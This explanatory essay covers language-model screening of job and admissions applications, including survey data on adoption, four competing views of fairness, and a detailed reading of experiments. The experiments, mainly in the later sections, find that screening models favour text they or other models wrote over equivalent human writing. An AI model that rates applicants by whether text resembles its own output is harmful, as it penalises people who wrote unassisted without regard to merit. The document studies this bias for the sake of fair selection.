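# When AI gatekeepers penalize people who cannot afford AI writing tools

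## Written applications and the language models that read them

A gatekeeper is a person, institution or system that decides who gets a job, university place, grant or loan, or who advances to the next round. Gatekeepers have long judged people partly by their writing, such as résumés, cover letters, admissions essays, grant proposals and loan requests. Some now use large language models for part of the reading. These are programs, like the one behind ChatGPT, trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce prose. Many applicants use the same kind of program to write their applications.

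If the model that reads applications favors the style of AI-generated text, applicants with a weak AI writing tool or none may lose out to people with the same record and better software. How much this matters depends first on how gatekeepers use the models and on how many applicants and gatekeepers use them.

### What a screening model does

A screening model, or screener, is a language model that scores, ranks or sorts applications before or instead of a human reader. Typically, the employer supplies a job description and some rules, the software adds the applicant's text, and the model returns a judgment in the form the employer requested. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested six forms of judgment on 210 résumés for 14 job roles, using four language models. In four of them, the model judges one applicant at a time, giving a yes or no, a grade on an ordered scale,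 a number, or a checklist that assesses each qualification separately. In the other two, the model compares applicants, either in pairs or by ranking a batch.

The form of the judgment affects its quality. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no verdicts did. In the paired comparisons, the order of the two résumés significantly affected which one the model chose, a tendency known as position bias.

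A score's effect depends on how the employer uses it. They may interview everyone who scores at least 70 out of 100, interview only the fifty highest scorers, or give the scores to a recruiter who reads the files from highest score to lowest. One applicant's better score doesn't reduce anyone else's chance of an interview if the pass mark is fixed, but if there are only fifty slots, each applicant who moves into the top fifty pushes another out.

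Having a recruiter at the end of the process is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Roy and colleagues point out that the screener can influence which applications get attention even when people keep formal authority over the decision. In a survey cited by HR Dive, a trade publication, only 26% of companies required human oversight of every rejection. This is only one survey, but it suggests that "a human makes the final decision" may be true only for the applicants a human gets to see.

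### How many gatekeepers use one

The best data on how common AI screening is come from hiring, but they are not very good. Estimates range from under 4% to 58%, and much of that spread arises because pollsters surveyed different groups and asked about different things.

The lowest figure comes from AMOSA's *KI in Jobsuche und Recruiting* (2026), a survey of 663 Swiss employers conducted in late 2025 for the labor authorities of Zurich and neighboring cantons. About 13% used AI somewhere in recruiting, mostly to write job advertisements, and 3.6% used it to screen or preselect applicants. The sample was not representative, so these percentages are rough, but employers probably use AI more to write advertisements than to judge applicants.

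German figures point to the same gap. *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt*, a discussion paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, found that 18% of surveyed establishments regularly used AI in their personnel departments in 2025, and another 7% were running pilots. Randstad (2025), a staffing company that polls German firms with the ifo Institute, asked firms that already used AI in recruiting what they used it for. Of these, 70% used it to write job advertisements, 33% to analyze résumés or questionnaires, and 31% to preselect applicants.

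SHRM, the main association of human resources professionals in the United States, surveyed 2,040 of them in February 2025 for its *2025 Talent Trends* series. It reported that 43% of organizations used AI in human resources and that 51% used it in recruiting. The 51% must be a share of the 43%, since any organization that recruits with AI is using AI in human resources. Among those that recruited with AI, 44% used it to screen résumés. Multiplying the three shares gives a little under 10% of organizations. SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026*, based on its next survey in December 2025, put AI use in recruiting at 27% of all organizations. If 44% of those still screened résumés with AI, that is about 12% of organizations. A fair guess is that one US employer in ten screens résumés with AI, with a wide margin of error.

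The guess of one in ten may be too high, because "AI" in these surveys may include older software that extracts job titles and keywords from résumés. But large employers use AI more than small ones. In the December survey, 60% of organizations with at least 5,000 employees had AI in human resources, against 33% of those with fewer than 100. In the German poll, 47% of large firms that recruited with AI used it to analyze résumés, against 23% of small ones. Large employers also receive more applications, so the share of applications that pass through a screener is likely higher than the share of employers that run one. The share of applications is the number that matters to applicants, but none of these surveys measured it.

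Companies that sell résumé-writing tools publish much higher figures. Resume Genius (2026) found that 87% of 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members used AI in at least one part of recruitment and that 58% used it to screen résumés. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), an online poll of 1,000 human resources employees, found that 73% of employers used AI in hiring decisions. Respondents may have answered honestly, but the questions were loose enough that a manager who once pasted a résumé into a chatbot could truthfully report using AI, even if the employer had no screening system. The companies also benefit when job seekers believe that a machine will read their résumés, so their polls are poor evidence of how many employers have deployed such systems.

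There is no comparable adoption figure for university admissions. The head of the admission practices committee at the US association for college admission counseling told Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, that the practice was so new that it was hard to tell how common it was. However, some named institutions describe the systems they run, which is rare in hiring.

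Virginia Tech (2025) gives the clearest description of how a language model scores application essays. Until 2025, two people scored each applicant's essays on a 12-point scale. Now one person and one language model do, and a second person steps in if the two scores differ by more than two points. The university trained the model on past essays and the scoring rubric. Staff make the final admissions decisions. The university received 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, each with four short essays, and its admissions chief told Gecker that the model would save at least 8,000 hours. The two-point rule limits how far the model can move a score without a check, but it is less effective against a small, consistent preference for a certain style, which could stay within two points on every essay.

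The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill drew complaints after its student newspaper reported that the university used AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays. The university says on its website that the output provides "data points" for trained human evaluators. At Caltech, a chatbot interviews applicants on video about research they submit, and faculty review the recording. Bloomberg Government's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that by January 2026 admissions departments across the country were turning to AI for help with essays and transcripts.

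The evidence is thinner still for loans and grants. The European Banking Authority's overview of AI in banking (EBA, 2025) lists creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring among its uses, and gives fast analysis of large amounts of data as the benefit. This documents the use of AI to assess borrowers, but does not show that a language model reads what they write. Prose style cannot affect a score computed only from income and repayment history. Funders could sort grant proposals with any of the methods that employers use, but surveys of employers and banks do not show how many funders do.

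### How many applicants write with AI

At least in hiring, applicants have adopted AI faster than gatekeepers. The Swiss study also covered 5,787 registered job seekers, and AMOSA found that 65% had used AI in their search at least once and 34% used it regularly. AI had helped 61% with application documents, while 3.6% of employers used it for screening.

Use is also rising quickly. APA-OTS's *Bewerbungsunterlagen* (2026), a press release from the Austrian job board karriere.at, reports that 50% of the board's users had prepared application documents with AI in 2026, up from 27% two years earlier. NACE, an association of college career offices and employers, found in *Ready or Reluctant?* (2026) that 46% of US students about to graduate had used AI in their job search. Its *Student Attitudes* had reported 33% for the previous year's class, with cover letters the most common use.

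All of these surveys rely on people's own accounts, and "used AI" covers many kinds of use. The Swiss category includes correcting, translating and adapting a document as well as writing one. Here, AI-written text means text that a language model drafted or rewrote, and unassisted text means text that someone wrote without a language model. A job seeker who asks a chatbot to fix the spelling has used AI but has not submitted AI-written text. The surveys therefore overstate how much AI-written text gatekeepers receive.

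In April 2023 the job marketplace Freelancer.com introduced a tool that drafts cover letters, and *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) analyzed the site's logs. Nearly 65% of eligible users tried the tool at least once, but it helped write only 16.8% of all cover letters. That figure excludes letters written in ChatGPT and pasted in, so it is a minimum for AI use overall.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) covers six application cycles of a program that prohibits AI-written essays. The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted only those it classed as AI-written with high confidence. They describe the resulting share of applicants as relatively high and probably an undercount, since detectors miss some AI text and the strict criterion leaves out essays written partly with AI.

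### What polish is

Suppose a warehouse worker applies for a job and has two facts to offer. In plain words:

> I worked in a warehouse for six years. I taught the new people to drive the forklift.

A language model might turn this into:

> I bring six years of hands-on warehouse experience, including responsibility for training new team members in forklift operation.

An employer who phoned the warehouse would check the same two things in either case. The difference is in polish, meaning qualities of wording, such as grammar, fluency, structure and tone, that can change without changing the stated facts.

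If the model had added that accidents fell by a third, it would have changed the facts, and a higher score for the second version would have nothing to do with polish. Words like "dedicated" or "results-driven" are harder to classify. They make a claim about the worker, but one that any applicant could make and that a former employer could hardly confirm or deny. Anyone measuring the effect of polish has to decide how to treat them.

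Applicants had unequal help with wording long before language models. Some have always had career coaches, paid editors or parents with degrees who reread their letters, and wealthy families still hire admissions consultants. A cheap chatbot could narrow that gap by editing for people who never had an editor, but it could also open a new gap between people with good tools and people without them.

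### From polish to a penalty

For the harm in the title to occur, four things have to be true together:

1. The screener rewards polish, so that AI-written text gets a better result than unassisted text stating the same facts.
2. Some applicants have no AI writing tool, or only a weak one.
3. Gatekeepers select those applicants less often as a result.
4. The difference in wording says nothing about their merit.

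Experiments such as *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) support the claim about rewards, and in the surveys above a large minority of applicants do not use AI. But that does not show that they cannot get it. Many of the American students who searched for jobs without AI told NACE that they would rather do the work themselves or did not need AI.

How much a higher score improves applicants' chances of selection depends on how many of them are close to the pass mark. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70 points, and two groups of 500 applicants have identical records. In each group, 100 people would reach 70 in their own words and another 40 would score between 67 and 69. If one group rewrites its applications with AI and the screener gives every rewritten text three extra points, that group gets 140 interviews and the other gets 100. Their selection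 rates, the share of each group's applicants who are chosen or passed on, are 28% and 20%. If hardly anyone had been just below 70, the same three points would have changed almost nothing. An experiment that reports only scores therefore cannot show how many people lose an interview.

A gap in selection also doesn't prove that an AI screener caused it. AMOSA found that regular AI users received about 48% more interview invitations than non-users, after adjusting for differences between the two groups, and that sending more applications explained only a small part of this. But hardly any employers in its companion survey screened with AI, so human readers probably issued most of those invitations. The regular users' applications may have been better, or the users may have differed from others in ways the adjustment missed.

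Merit is the most contested of the four conditions because it depends on what the gatekeeper is choosing people for. Fluent prose matters little for driving a forklift but a lot for being a press officer, so an employer hiring a press officer is not obviously wrong to reward it. Even then, a letter drafted by a language model may be weak evidence of how the applicant writes.

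## Four views of what is wrong and what should be done

People who study selection, or do it for a living, disagree about which of these four conditions is the real problem. Some object to the screener's preference for AI-written text and want to remove it. Others would rather give everyone the tools. Some economists think gatekeepers can no longer learn much from good prose, and many universities want applicants to write their own essays. These are arguments about fairness and about what an application is for, so experiments can inform them but not settle them. Several people who make one of these arguments also accept part of another.

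### The preference is an unfair penalty

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang argue that a screener that favors its own style rewards applicants for access to a particular tool and penalizes those without it, even when they are equally qualified. On their view, an employer uses a screener to find out who fits the job, so if it ranks one of two applicants with the same record lower because of the software used to write the application, the ranking is wrong and harms someone who did nothing to cause the error.

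They add that the usual safeguards would miss the problem. Researchers who study fairness in hiring software mostly look for gaps between demographic groups, and they examine the screener on its own. This bias depends on both the model that wrote the text and the model that reads it, so an auditor who varies only the applicants' names will not find it. The styles that dominant models favor could also become entrenched in the applicant pool over many rounds of hiring, which might widen inequities and make the people selected more alike.

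Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, call the problem "technological stratification", meaning that an applicant's chances depend on which tools the applicant and the employer happen to use. They expect the burden to fall mostly on poorer people, who cannot pay for the best models. They also point out that losing a stronger applicant because of a worse letter is a more serious error than advancing a weaker one because of a better letter. An interviewer will probably notice the weaker applicant, but nobody ever meets the stronger one, who may well conclude that their qualifications fell short. The employer cannot see the problem either, because it does not know which software each applicant used.

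*AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest complaint. The bias it tests for is discrimination "against humans in general", and its design comes from a well-known test for ethnic discrimination, in which researchers sent Swedish employers identical application letters under Swedish-sounding and Arab-sounding names. The models in the study chose between products and between academic papers, not between job applicants, but the same reasoning applies to applicants. A model that picks a product because another model described it is treating the style of the description as evidence about the product, which Laurito and colleagues presume is normally a bad inference. They warn that the cost of a language model could become a "tax" on taking part in the market fairly. Small disadvantages could also compound, since people who lose one opportunity have less money to pursue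 the next.

Laurito's group also identifies the weak point in this position, that a model may prefer AI-written text because it is better written. They therefore count a preference as bias only where models favor AI-written text more often than human judges do. For the academic papers, they left open whether the preference was bias, partly because an abstract's style can fairly represent the style of the whole paper.

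This view's remedies are fairly modest. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* proposes that employers disclose whether AI screens résumés and what safeguards they have, and that outside auditors test for self-preference, a model's tendency to favor text it produced. Pagan and colleagues want employers to repeat such tests as models change and to choose the screeners that are least affected by which AI tool an applicant used. They say their findings do not show that AI screening is worse overall than screening by people.

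### AI gives more people the help that some always had

In *To me, it's an access question*, Eaton interviewed Emily Pacheco, an admissions professional who finds the alarm over AI essays selective. She says nobody objected when wealthy families paid thousands for essay coaching, but now that a free program offers similar help to everyone, people call it unethical. When she suspects that a student used AI, she thinks, "Good job." She is much harsher about colleges that run AI detectors, and considers the practice discriminatory if they don't also flag essays that a parent or coach plainly wrote.

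Better writing may also serve the reader. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) separate two explanations of why well-written résumés do better. On the clarity view, good writing helps the employer draw the right conclusions from information about education, skills and past jobs. On the signaling view, the writing is itself a clue to the applicant's ability. If clarity is what matters, they argue, almost anything that improves applicants' writing is likely to be beneficial. Employers choose with better information, and software can help one more applicant at no extra cost. The tool they studied suggested corrections to text that job seekers had written themselves, and the readers were human employers, so their argument fits AI editing better than AI drafting and applies less directly to AI screeners.

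*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* makes the related point that AI may help applicants communicate their ideas more clearly by reducing the burden of writing. This matters most for someone who knows the work well but struggles to write in English, because an unassisted application may obscure the facts the gatekeeper needs.

*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) describes the same hope for college essays. Students without tutors, essay coaches or a well-funded writing center can use a language model instead, and it is rational for poorer applicants to rely on one more heavily. But Lee's team doesn't think access is enough. Better-off students may prompt the models more skillfully and blend the suggestions into their own text, while a poorer applicant could be hurt by using the same tool if admissions readers distrust polish that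 seems out of keeping with the rest of the file.

According to the access argument, AI writing tools should be made more widely available and AI screeners should keep rewarding polish, so that people who never had an editor can earn that reward too. Someone who wants to neutralize the preference for polish could reply that an applicant with halting English gains just as much from a screener that ignores fluency. That is true when applications differ only in wording, but not when poor writing leaves the facts unclear, because a screener cannot give credit for experience it cannot identify.

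### Good prose no longer identifies good applicants

Galdin and Silbert (2025) argue in *Making Talk Cheap* that tailoring a cover letter to a particular job used to take time and effort, and that more capable workers found it easier. Employers could therefore learn something about applicants from the letter beyond the facts in it. Language models have removed most of that effort. If anyone can produce a tailored, well-written letter in seconds, employers can no longer use it to tell who can do the job.

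On this account, the main losers are capable applicants, whether or not they use AI, because they have lost a way of showing what they can do. Galdin and Silbert study a marketplace for freelance work and consider the extreme case in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers would then have to rely on the price each worker asks and on visible records such as past ratings. Neither is a good substitute, because the records are a poor guide to the ability that letters used to reveal, and abler workers tend to have higher costs, so they can't easily win by asking for less.

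On this view, a screener that rewards polish is rewarding something that is no longer informative. Removing polish from the screener's criteria might end an injustice to some applicants, but it would not restore the information the employer has lost.

The natural response is to look at other evidence. The Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* suggests live conversations and perhaps live tests, especially for higher-value jobs. Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Platforms could also use AI to point employers to workers who have completed similar jobs, and applicants would do better to show past work than to write eloquently about themselves.

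An economist writing for Knowledge at Wharton likewise argues that language models are changing how candidates can signal their quality and their interest in a job. The economist also notes that a firm sometimes has to sort through 250 or more candidates for one role. This makes the advice hard to follow, because an employer can't talk to that many people and still needs some way to decide whom to call. The written application is probably the cheapest one it has. Past work isn't a neutral replacement either, since people early in their careers have little of it.

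### Applicants should write for themselves

Universities that forbid AI writing justify the ban by appealing to honesty and the purpose of the essay. The University of Notre Dame says it values each applicant's "unique voice, thoughts, and experiences", which it believes no AI or third party can replicate. It asks for short essays to get to know applicants more personally, outside their academic profile. An essay that a model wrote can't serve that purpose, however well it reads. Notre Dame lets applicants use AI to check spelling and grammar, or to brainstorm before they write. But it may revoke an offer of admission, or expel a student, over material that AI generated, drafted or substantially wrote.

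Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process* puts more weight on honesty. Applicants certify that everything they submit is "my own work, factually true, and honestly presented". Brown allows AI for spelling and grammar but bars any other use of it in application content.

Both universities accept the Common Application and adopt its definition of fraud, which covers applicants who pass off as their own either another person's thoughts and language or the substantive output of an AI system. The written rule therefore treats a ghostwriter and a chatbot alike, which partly answers Pacheco but does not address her complaint about enforcement. Brown verifies the applications of a small random sample of students who have chosen to enroll, but it does this by asking school counselors to confirm a few details the students reported, which does not establish who wrote their essays.

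The public policy program in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* required applicants to attest that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and in 2023 it extended the statement to generative AI. Admissions essays have traditionally let applicants show writing ability, motivation and fit with a program, beyond grades and test scores. AI can improve an essay while making it weaker evidence of what the applicant could have written alone. If a program selects partly for writing ability, its readers would therefore have a reason to give a suspected AI essay less weight even if applicants had made no promise about AI.

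An employer that never banned AI can't accuse applicants who use it of breaking a promise, but it may still value a letter that someone took the trouble to write. According to *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learn that applicants use language models value good letters written by people more.

Discounting AI writing is a problem because readers usually have to guess whether AI was used. An applicant's penalty may then depend on who reads the application and what that person takes for a sign of AI.

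### Where the views can be combined

People holding these four views would respond differently if a screener scored the AI rewrite of the warehouse worker's two sentences above the plain version. Someone who sees an unfair penalty would want the two scores to be equal. Someone who defends access could accept unequal scores if the worker could get the rewrite for free. An employer who followed Galdin and Silbert's argument would disregard the wording and watch the worker drive a forklift. A gatekeeper who had asked for applicants' own words would want the plain version to score higher.

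People can consistently hold more than one of these views. Pagan and colleagues, for example, accept that AI has made applications less informative in general, but add that screeners then favor applications written with whichever models better-off applicants can afford.

Pacheco defends AI help and doubts that the college essay is worth keeping. She would welcome AI readers if colleges measured and corrected the AI's bias, a position close to that of the people who want audits. She told Eaton that she had worked at an institution that did the opposite, giving each applicant an AI-generated score and telling its human readers to match it.

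Notre Dame and Brown require applicants to use their own words but let them proofread with AI, a small concession to the access argument that is a real help to students who write English as a second language. However, proofreading is hard to separate from composing. The warehouse rewrite corrects no errors, and a strict reader would probably call it composing.

A university that bans AI writing and also screens applications with AI needs to audit its screener more than a university without such a ban. Applicants who follow the rule submit unassisted text, so if the screener prefers AI-written text, the university penalizes them and rewards applicants who broke the rule.

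Other combinations don't work. A college can't encourage applicants to have AI draft their essays and then treat the result as fraud. A gatekeeper that wants to judge unaided writing can't rely on a screener built to ignore style, because style is part of what the gatekeeper is judging. Lee and colleagues say that colleges may have to give essays less weight, require applicants to disclose AI help, or redesign the questions to draw out specific detail and reflection, which models imitate less convincingly. The right choice depends on what the college wants to learn from the essay, which can't be determined by measuring the screener.

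### The questions that divide them

Much of the rest of the disagreement would shrink if six questions had firm answers.

1. How large is the preference? If it only breaks ties between near-equals, it does less harm than if it lifts weak applicants over strong ones, and the case for compulsory audits is weaker.
2. Does it depend on the tool? If screeners reward every chatbot's prose alike, free tools could close most of the gap. If they favor particular models, a free but weak tool would leave poorer applicants behind, and someone with an expensive tool could still lose by picking the wrong one.
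3. Who goes without? Pagan and colleagues assume that people who can't pay must run small models on their own computers, while Lee and colleagues describe language models as largely free and widely available. Some people also abstain on principle or because a rule tells them to, and cheaper software would do nothing for them.
4. What does polish reveal? If it mainly makes facts easier to read, spreading it should help both sides. If it used to reveal ability, spreading it destroys information, and van Inwegen and colleagues accept that writing assistance would then lead to poor hiring decisions.
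5. What does the law require? Discrimination law protects particular groups, and people without good software are not one of them. A legal challenge may therefore depend on whether the penalty falls more heavily on a group that the law does protect.
6. Would a remedy work? An employer can tell its screener to ignore style, a university can ban AI writing, and a government could pay for everyone's software. But the screener may go on preferring polish, applicants may ignore the ban, and people may use the same software with very different skill.

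## Do screening models prefer AI-written job applications?

In experiments so far, large language models usually prefer AI-written applications. When a model chooses between two versions of a résumé, one with the job seeker's own career summary and one with a summary the model wrote, it picks the version with its own summary nearly every time. It is hard to tell how much of this preference is due to polish, because the AI-written summaries often highlight different facts as well. There is also very little evidence from the screening models that employers actually use.

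### The résumé experiment

The main evidence comes from *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. Xu, Li and Jiang began with 2,484 anonymized résumés from LiveCareer, a résumé-building site. Job seekers had written these résumés before AI writing tools became common. Cleaning the data and discarding résumés without a summary left 2,245 across 24 occupational categories.

A résumé's summary is the short paragraph at the top where applicants describe their experience and goals. Xu's team changed only this part, because a model that rewrote the job history might invent something. They deleted each summary, gave the rest of the résumé to a language model, and asked for a new summary of 30 to 80 words. They used nine models, three from OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo) and six that anyone can download, the largest being LLaMA 3.3-70B, Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3.

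Xu's team put each new summary back into the résumé and left everything else unchanged. Each model then screened two versions of the same résumé, one with its own summary and one with the job seeker's. It was asked which candidate's résumé was stronger and had to answer "A" or "B". The prompt mentioned "a job position" but did not describe one.

The six larger models chose their own summaries more than 96% of the time. The three smaller ones showed much weaker preferences.

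Position bias can't explain the 96% win rate for the AI-written summary. The researchers put the two versions in random order, so a model that always answered "A" would have chosen its own text about half the time. Order effects can be large in such tests, and Roy and colleagues found that two of their four screeners picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first. Here, the preference for the AI-written summary outweighed any such effect.

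A bigger problem is that the two summaries did not state the same facts. The model never saw the applicant's summary. It wrote a new one from the rest of the résumé and could pick the most impressive material. In one published example, the job seeker's summary said they wanted a customer service position that would use their "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4o's summary instead mentioned a degree from Ohio State, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. Those facts were elsewhere in both versions of the résumé, but opening the summary with them makes them hard to miss. A human recruiter might well prefer GPT-4o's version too, and for good reason.

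The summaries were also only loosely matched in length. The limit of 30 to 80 words roughly covers the middle half of the job seekers' summaries, but GPT-4o-mini's median summary had 66 words, against 50 for the job seekers, and its shortest had 49. Even the shortest AI summary was therefore longer than about half of the job seekers' summaries, and had more room for qualifications.

### What a bias of 82% means

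Xu's team used a regression to try to separate the effect of authorship from that of quality. Software measured each summary's word count, sentence length, vocabulary, grammar, punctuation and emotional tone, and how closely it matched the rest of the résumé in wording and meaning. The regression then estimated how often a screener would choose a summary it had written over a human-written one if the two scored the same on all these measures.

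For each screener the regression produces a number, β. If *p* is the probability that the screener chooses its own summary, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *e*^β

In the estimates in the paper's appendix, β for GPT-4o is 2.305. That makes the right-hand side about 10, so the odds are ten to one and GPT-4o would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human-written one 9% of the time. The paper defines bias as the difference between the two:

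bias = *p* − (1 − *p*) = 91% − 9% = 82%

A screener that chose each summary half the time would have a bias of zero on this scale, and one that chose its own summary 82% of the time would have a bias of 64%.

Several later accounts confuse the measured bias with how often the models chose their own text. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), a press page from Xu's own university, reports "self-preference rates" of roughly 67% to 82%. Pagan and colleagues likewise write that the models favored their own résumés "67–82% of the time". A bias of 67% to 82% means that the models chose their own text in about 83% to 91% of cases, so the misreading makes the preference look weaker than it was. The mistake is easy to make because the conference abstract of *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* also uses "self-preference rates",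 for a range of 68% to 92%.

The larger models' bias is 68% to 88% in the paper's main results and 67% to 82% in the appendix estimates. The difference matters little in practice, because even at the bottom of either range the screener chooses its own summary more than four times out of five.

These percentages are estimates for hypothetical pairs of summaries with identical measurements. In the real pairs, each of the larger models chose the human-written summary fewer than 90 times out of 2,245, so the regression has little data on when these models choose human-written summaries.

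### Whether the screeners were rewarding polish

The best evidence on polish is a check that Xu's team put in the appendix. They asked each model to revise the applicant's own summary instead of writing a new one. They told it to make the summary clearer and more polished, keep every qualification and claim, add no skills or achievements, and stay close to the original length. This is nearly a true paired test, in which a screener sees two versions of one applicant's material that differ only in how they were written.

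The table compares the two experiments. Each cell gives the share of choices that would go to the AI-written summary, calculated from the regression estimates in the appendix, with the bias in brackets.

| Screener | AI composed a new summary | AI revised the applicant's summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% (82%) | 74% (49%) |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 89% (79%) | 84% (69%) |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 89% (78%) | 73% (47%) |
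| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% (72%) | 82% (64%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% (68%) | 77% (54%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 83% (67%) | 82% (63%) |
| Mistral-7B | 64% (28%) | 63% (26%) |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | 56% (12%) | 52% (3%) |
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 49% (−1%) | 47% (−6%) |

The preference shrank but did not go away. It fell a lot for GPT-4o and Qwen, which suggests that much of their original preference was for the facts that the new summaries had moved to the top. GPT-4-turbo's preference barely changed. All six of the larger models would still choose the revised text between 73% and 84% of the time. These are the paper's most useful numbers for anyone worried about applicants without AI, because a chatbot can make this kind of revision in seconds without adding any new claims.

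The published examples show how little an AI revision has to change. GPT-4-turbo turned one applicant's "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic with over 20 years of customer service expertise" into a "committed and results-oriented professional" with the same 20 years. The original was not badly written, and the revision added no information for an employer. Some smaller models followed instructions less closely. LLaMA 3.2-1B wrote that the same applicant had a history of "driving business growth", which the original had not claimed. The check therefore isolates the effect of wording better for the large models than for the small ones.

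Using text measurements to control for quality can make the bias estimate too high or too low. Word counts and similarity scores don't measure whether a paragraph makes a convincing case for hiring someone, so the estimate probably still includes some real differences in quality. But tone, sentence length and vocabulary are part of polish. If a screener favors a confident tone and AI supplies one, the regression attributes that advantage to tone and leaves it out of the bias estimate. The applicant who wrote without AI is still at a disadvantage, so the controlled figures could understate that applicant's loss.

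Xu's team also recruited 18 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each of them to judge 30 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. Half of them compared human-written summaries with ones by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA 3.3-70B, and the rest compared one model's summaries with another's. Three people judged each type of comparison. All three models chose their own summary even where the annotators had judged the human-written one equal or better, which is a bias of 100% on the paper's scale.

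That figure rests on only 30 pairs per model, and only the pairs in which people favored the human-written summary could have revealed a bias. The annotators were also told to pick the summary that represented the original résumé more effectively, whereas the screeners had to pick the stronger candidate. A modest, accurate paragraph could be the better summary while making the applicant look weaker.

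### From pairs to shortlists

A forced choice shows which version a screener prefers, but not by how much. If a screener always rated the AI-written version one point higher out of 100, that version would win every comparison. But one point would rarely matter between applicants whose records differed by 20 points.

To get closer to a real hiring decision, Xu, Li and Jiang simulated shortlists. For each run, they drew five applicants from one occupational category and included a human-written summary of each applicant and one written by the model acting as screener. The screener received all ten summaries in random order and chose four finalists. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B each did this 30 times in each of the 24 categories. An unbiased screener would, on average, choose two human-written and two AI-written summaries.

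The researchers report that simulated applicants whose summaries were written by the screening model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture and automobiles. The Robert H. Smith School of Business suggests that standardized language in business résumés may explain the pattern, though the simulation did not test this.

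The paper gives no formula for these percentages, which could be read in at least three ways. In ordinary English, "60% more likely" compares one group's chance with the other's. But the results chart is labeled as self-preference bias, which the paper elsewhere defines as a difference between two selection rates. The percentages could also compare the number of places AI-written summaries won with the two that an unbiased screener would give them. The table shows how many of the four places AI-written summaries would take under each reading.

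| What the percentage compares | AI-written places if 23% | AI-written places if 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI-written summary relative to a human-written one | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Chance of an AI-written summary relative to an unbiased screener | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Difference between the two selection rates, in percentage points | 2.6 | 3.5 |

On the ordinary reading, the selection rates in the most affected occupation would be about 49% for AI-written summaries and 31% for human-written ones. On the last reading, they would be 70% and 10%. It is also unclear why the paper's introduction gives a range of about 15% to 68% for what seems to be the same comparison.

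Even at the largest of these figures, some human-written summaries were selected. Each pool contained five AI-written summaries for only four places, so a screener that selected only by authorship could have filled every place with AI-written ones. On average, the screeners did not do this, because the applicants were now different people and the differences between them also affected selection.

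The simulation differs from a real hiring round in several ways. The screeners were given only the ten summaries, without the rest of each résumé, so an AI-written summary could win a place by mentioning a qualification that the applicant's own summary had left out. Access to the full résumé would probably make the penalty smaller. Every applicant also competed against a second version of themselves, and every AI user had the same model as the screener. Finally, the simulation offered four places for ten entries, while employers often choose a few people from hundreds. A fixed advantage in score usually matters more, in relative terms, when a smaller share of applicants is selected, so this difference would make the penalty worse than in the simulation.

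The researchers also didn't label some applicants as better qualified than others, so the simulation can't show how often AI-written text puts a weaker applicant ahead of a stronger one who wrote unassisted.

### Products, papers and films

Laurito and colleagues found a similar preference outside hiring. They collected 109 product listings from an online shop and 100 scientific papers, and had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new product descriptions and abstracts. They then asked eight models to choose between the human-written and AI-written versions when deciding which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review.

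The product test kept the facts in the two descriptions fairly equal. GPT-4 reduced each human-written listing to a list of features without the sales language, and the writing model worked from that list. The preference was about as strong whether or not the writing model was instructed to make the product attractive to buyers.

Seven of the eight models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 79% and 96% of the time, and its abstracts between 70% and 82% of the time. The smallest model, Qwen1.5-4B, chose GPT-4's text about half the time. Text by the older GPT-3.5 won less often. These figures are win rates, so they can't be compared directly with Xu's bias figures. A win rate of 79% would be a bias of 58%.

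GPT-4 also favored whichever product came first, recommending it about 75% of the time. Laurito's team showed every pair in both orders, which kept position bias from helping either text. But a model that picks the first option both times gives each text one win, which pulls the measured preference toward 50%. The underlying preference may therefore have been stronger than reported.

To find out whether the AI-written text was simply better, the researchers asked human research assistants to make similar choices without knowing who had written what. For products, the assistants chose GPT-4's description in 59 of 214 cases and the human-written one in 138, with no preference in the rest. GPT-4's description was therefore chosen in 30% of the cases where they had a preference. The models favored the AI-written text, and the quality of the writing can't easily explain this difference unless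 the models' choices reflected some merit that people missed.

For the abstracts, however, the assistants chose GPT-4's version in 167 of 279 cases, or 65% of those in which they had a preference. People could therefore share most of the models' preference for AI-written abstracts. If job applications resemble abstracts more than product listings, comparing the models with human readers would make the bias look much smaller.

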